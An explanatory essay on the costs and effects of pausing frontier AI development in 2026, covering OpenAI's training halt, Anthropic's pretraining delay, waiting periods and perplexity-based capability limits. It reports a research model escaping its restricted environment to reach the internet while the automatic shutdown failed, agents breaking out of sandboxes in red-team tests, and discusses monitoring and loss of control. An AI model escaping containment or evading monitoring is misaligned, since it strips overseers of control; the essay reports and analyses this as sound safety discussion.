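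On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for more than two hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

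OpenAI did not resume training the model that had caused the incident. It planned a new run with better alignment training, so it lost some of the computation already used on that model as well as the 11 days.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident or concern had led to the decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

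During the delay, Anthropic is revising its training data and improving the protection of its *model weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who stole them could run the model on their own computers. Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* reports that smaller internal experiments continue. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count indicates how much work there was, but not how many of the issues would have caused an incident.

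### Where the costs arise

Processors lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion for a cluster that will be obsolete in five years. Each idle week wastes about $38 million, and six idle weeks waste about $230 million. Developers can avoid much of this cost if they have other work ready. If other projects can use three-quarters of the machines, the six-week loss falls to about $58 million.

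New safeguards can delay development by more than the pause in which a company introduces them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of processors would need twelve weeks to do ten weeks of this work. The two-week delay would be as long as the August pause, and it would recur with every further ten weeks of work. Investigating an incident is a one-off expense. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computation for investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million.

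People also have to leave other projects. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mainly from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and running models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. A hundred people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half years of work. That time isn't entirely lost, because fixing a fault early may save a longer repair later. But if the staff don't return in January, capabilities research will still be without them after pretraining starts.

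Postponed revenue is harder to estimate. A company can keep selling its current models during a delay. If all its later models also arrive six weeks late, each stays on sale for as long as planned, and much of the income is delayed rather than lost. The loss lasts longer when customers switch to a rival.

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical scenario in which a paused Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. When Anthropic actually announced a delay, its shares rose 15.9% that day. A company's share price therefore doesn't always fall when it announces a delay, but the rise is hardly proof that this one was profitable, because Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and share prices move for many reasons.

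A company can also lose its lead during a delay. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth of a 12-month lead. If rivals pause for the same length of time, the lead stays the same.

### How much capability arrives late?

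The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 to 15 points a year. If a six-week delay stopped all progress and the developer never made up for it, the loss at the higher rate would be

$$15\times\frac{6}{52}\approx 1.7\text{ points}$$

If progress at Anthropic has become twice as fast, as METR estimated, six weeks there could be worth about twice as much.

Smaller-scale research during the delay lowers the figure. Researchers test new data mixtures and training methods on small models, where mistakes waste little computing power, and use the best ones in the next large run. A run delayed from November to January can use six more weeks of these findings. If three-quarters of normal progress comes from work that continues during the delay, the loss is about 0.4 points, or ten and a half days of progress.

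Developers can't learn everything from small experiments. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the later stages of training can't start until pretraining has produced a model. Delaying a large run therefore also delays what developers learn from it.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. At the index's usual pace, two or three days equal about 0.1 points. The estimate comes from a simulation, not from observing a delayed company, and much of the difference between 1.7 and 0.1 depends on how much research the company can do without starting the large run.

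These estimates also cover only one developer, Anthropic. If a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the public doesn't have to wait for Anthropic's.

### Can a developer catch up afterwards?

During a pause, a developer can keep buying processors and collecting ideas, so it may make up some of the lost time when it resumes. People who study AI risk call this buildup an *overhang*. But the developer cannot recover the computing time that its existing processors lose while idle.

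Suppose a training run would take 12 weeks but starts six weeks late. If the company adds 10% more processors during the delay, and training speeds up in proportion, the run takes 10.9 weeks, so the company recovers about one of the six weeks. To recover all six, it would need to double its processors in that time. Extra hardware alone is therefore unlikely to cancel out a short delay.

Over a year, the effect could be much larger. If the developer doubles its hardware and finds methods that need half as much computation, its first large run after the pause can use the equivalent of four times as much computation as before. Capability might then jump close to where it would have been without the pause, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between. Paul Christiano similarly feared that holding back RLHF would make later progress more abrupt.

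The catch-up argument is therefore strongest against a pause that stops only large training runs while research and hardware purchases continue, and weaker against one that also limits research. Even if capability catches up completely, the extra time may have been useful for safety work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers could have done little with extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He thinks today's models are capable enough, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Researchers can keep studying existing models while developers delay larger ones.

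### Making a new model wait before it helps with research

Anthropic announced a second restriction along with its delay. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. As Teknófilo explains, staff can still use it for safety work once they consider it safe for internal use. The rule does not set a date for public release.

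In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people. One would be a waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it.

Postponing pretraining delays the new model itself, whereas a waiting period delays the model's contribution to the next one. Researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets them back by

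$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the loss from a 14-day wait is about 4.7 days. If it would make research four times as fast, the loss is 10.5 days. The wait therefore slows research most when each new model would speed it up most, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

The loss also repeats with every model. Six models that each speed up research by half would add up to about four weeks of delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström gets a higher figure because he assumes that research stops completely during each 14-day wait. He supposes that six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where people lose control. That would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers hopelessly little.

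The AI Futures Project's model gives these median delays, all with high uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Until AI can do all AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

By these estimates, a 14-day wait after every new model slows development far more than a single six-week delay to pretraining. But the project assumed the 14-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might get around such a rule by improving its models in many small steps, unless regulators measured the total change.

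### Setting a limit on capability instead of time

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on how capable a model is, which developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit and milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

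Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the one that actually comes next. The logarithm of perplexity, also called the *loss*, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. The table combines figures from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities are geometric means, worked out from the losses on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

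| Model | Loss | Probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI measured its models' losses on parts of its own code that it had kept out of training. Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in what the models could do, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He therefore wants developers to be ready before they enter the next range of losses, even though nobody knows what to expect there.

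The length of the delay depends on when researchers reach the monitoring milestone. Nobody has to wait if they reach it before any model reaches the limit, but if they take two years longer, every developer that reaches the limit in that time has to wait. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research will keep up.

A perplexity limit slows pretraining but still allows other ways of improving a model. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress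 up to late 2025. Developers would need a second measure to cover improvements from RL and reasoning.

Companies also train and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could achieve, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach that limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), but The Vanguard USA found no sign that another developer had agreed to it.

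### Does stopping early save time later?

OpenAI's September pause is the best recent evidence that stopping can reveal faults. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's own settings, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

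In another case, OpenAI noticed problems while staff were using a new model under monitoring. It paused their access, used the time to turn what it had observed into new tests and to strengthen the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither shows that the company reached a usable system sooner than it would have without pausing. Outside evidence about OpenAI's security is mixed. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in the company's internal system. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

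The two-week pause in August also did not prevent the incident in September, after which the company had to stop again for 11 days. Better monitoring may have helped people notice that incident quickly, and the new safeguards may have prevented others that nobody can count.

The rule for reviews also applies to stopping early. Suppose an incident would later take a developer 100 days of repairs, rebuilding and investigations, while fixing the same fault now takes 10. A 42-day delay saves time on average only if the chance of such a fault is above 47%, assuming the delay is long enough to find it. If continued research reduces the time actually lost to three days, a chance above about 3% is enough.

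The more easily a developer can make up for a delay, the easier it is to justify the delay as a way of saving time, but the less it postpones dangerous capabilities, which is awkward for people who want to slow AI down.

Lost trust could make an incident more damaging. After the July attack, OpenAI faced a Senate investigation and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Answering investigators and affected organisations takes people away from other work, and customers may hesitate to buy. Nobody has shown how many days this delayed development, or how much of the delay an earlier pause would have prevented.

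The evidence lacks a comparison of similar projects in which some stop at the first warning and others continue. Researchers would have to follow each project until it produced a usable system and count every repair, abandoned run and later pause. Comparing companies that paused with companies that didn't is unreliable, because a company is more likely to pause when it already has a problem. A responsible developer wouldn't continue developing a dangerous model just to provide a comparison, but it could safely run the experiment on small models with minor faults, choosing at random which runs to stop early.

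### Should one company slow down alone?

Amodei wants to slow development but calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has benefits, authoritarian states could build it first, and he believes it can be safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He also thinks a company that slows down voluntarily sets an example, because other companies tend to copy practices that help a rival recruit staff. He acknowledges that Anthropic also speeds up development by being at the front of the field.

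Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but the AI Futures Project estimates that these measures would gain much less, from days for the pretraining delay to five months for the longest proposed wait. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants them to be longer. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

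Häggström goes further, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. He supports the position known as "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". His argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether one company's withdrawal would make it less likely, not on whether stopping saves development time. If rivals carried on at the same pace, the world would gain little time, but the company would no longer be adding to the danger and might persuade others to stop.

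People who fear rivals more think a company that slows down alone gives up influence to less careful developers. Zvi thinks this worry is manageable with China because he believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone, since the answer would separate Amodei's fear of falling behind from his other objections.

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems. Smarter models could protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he says this need does not excuse recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). A waiting period that still allows safety work partly addresses his argument, because a new model can be used for defence before it is used to build its successor.

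Some critics worry more about who would gain from new rules. Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. A regulator with that power could stop a safe model by mistake, and a large company can afford lawyers and audits more easily than a small one. Some provisions of existing American state laws apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute that this spares them the burden, according to Lawfare.

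Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after it reportedly filed to go public. The timing is a reason to examine the company's motives, but it doesn't show whether a slowdown would be good or bad. A rule that delays every leading developer equally would protect their current positions, whatever its purpose, while a company that delays only itself risks losing its lead.

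Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down either. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and TechSpot reports that the calls to slow down have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. In an open letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to coordinate later, not for an immediate slowdown. With such tools, a company could check whether its rivals had slowed down too before it risked its own lead.
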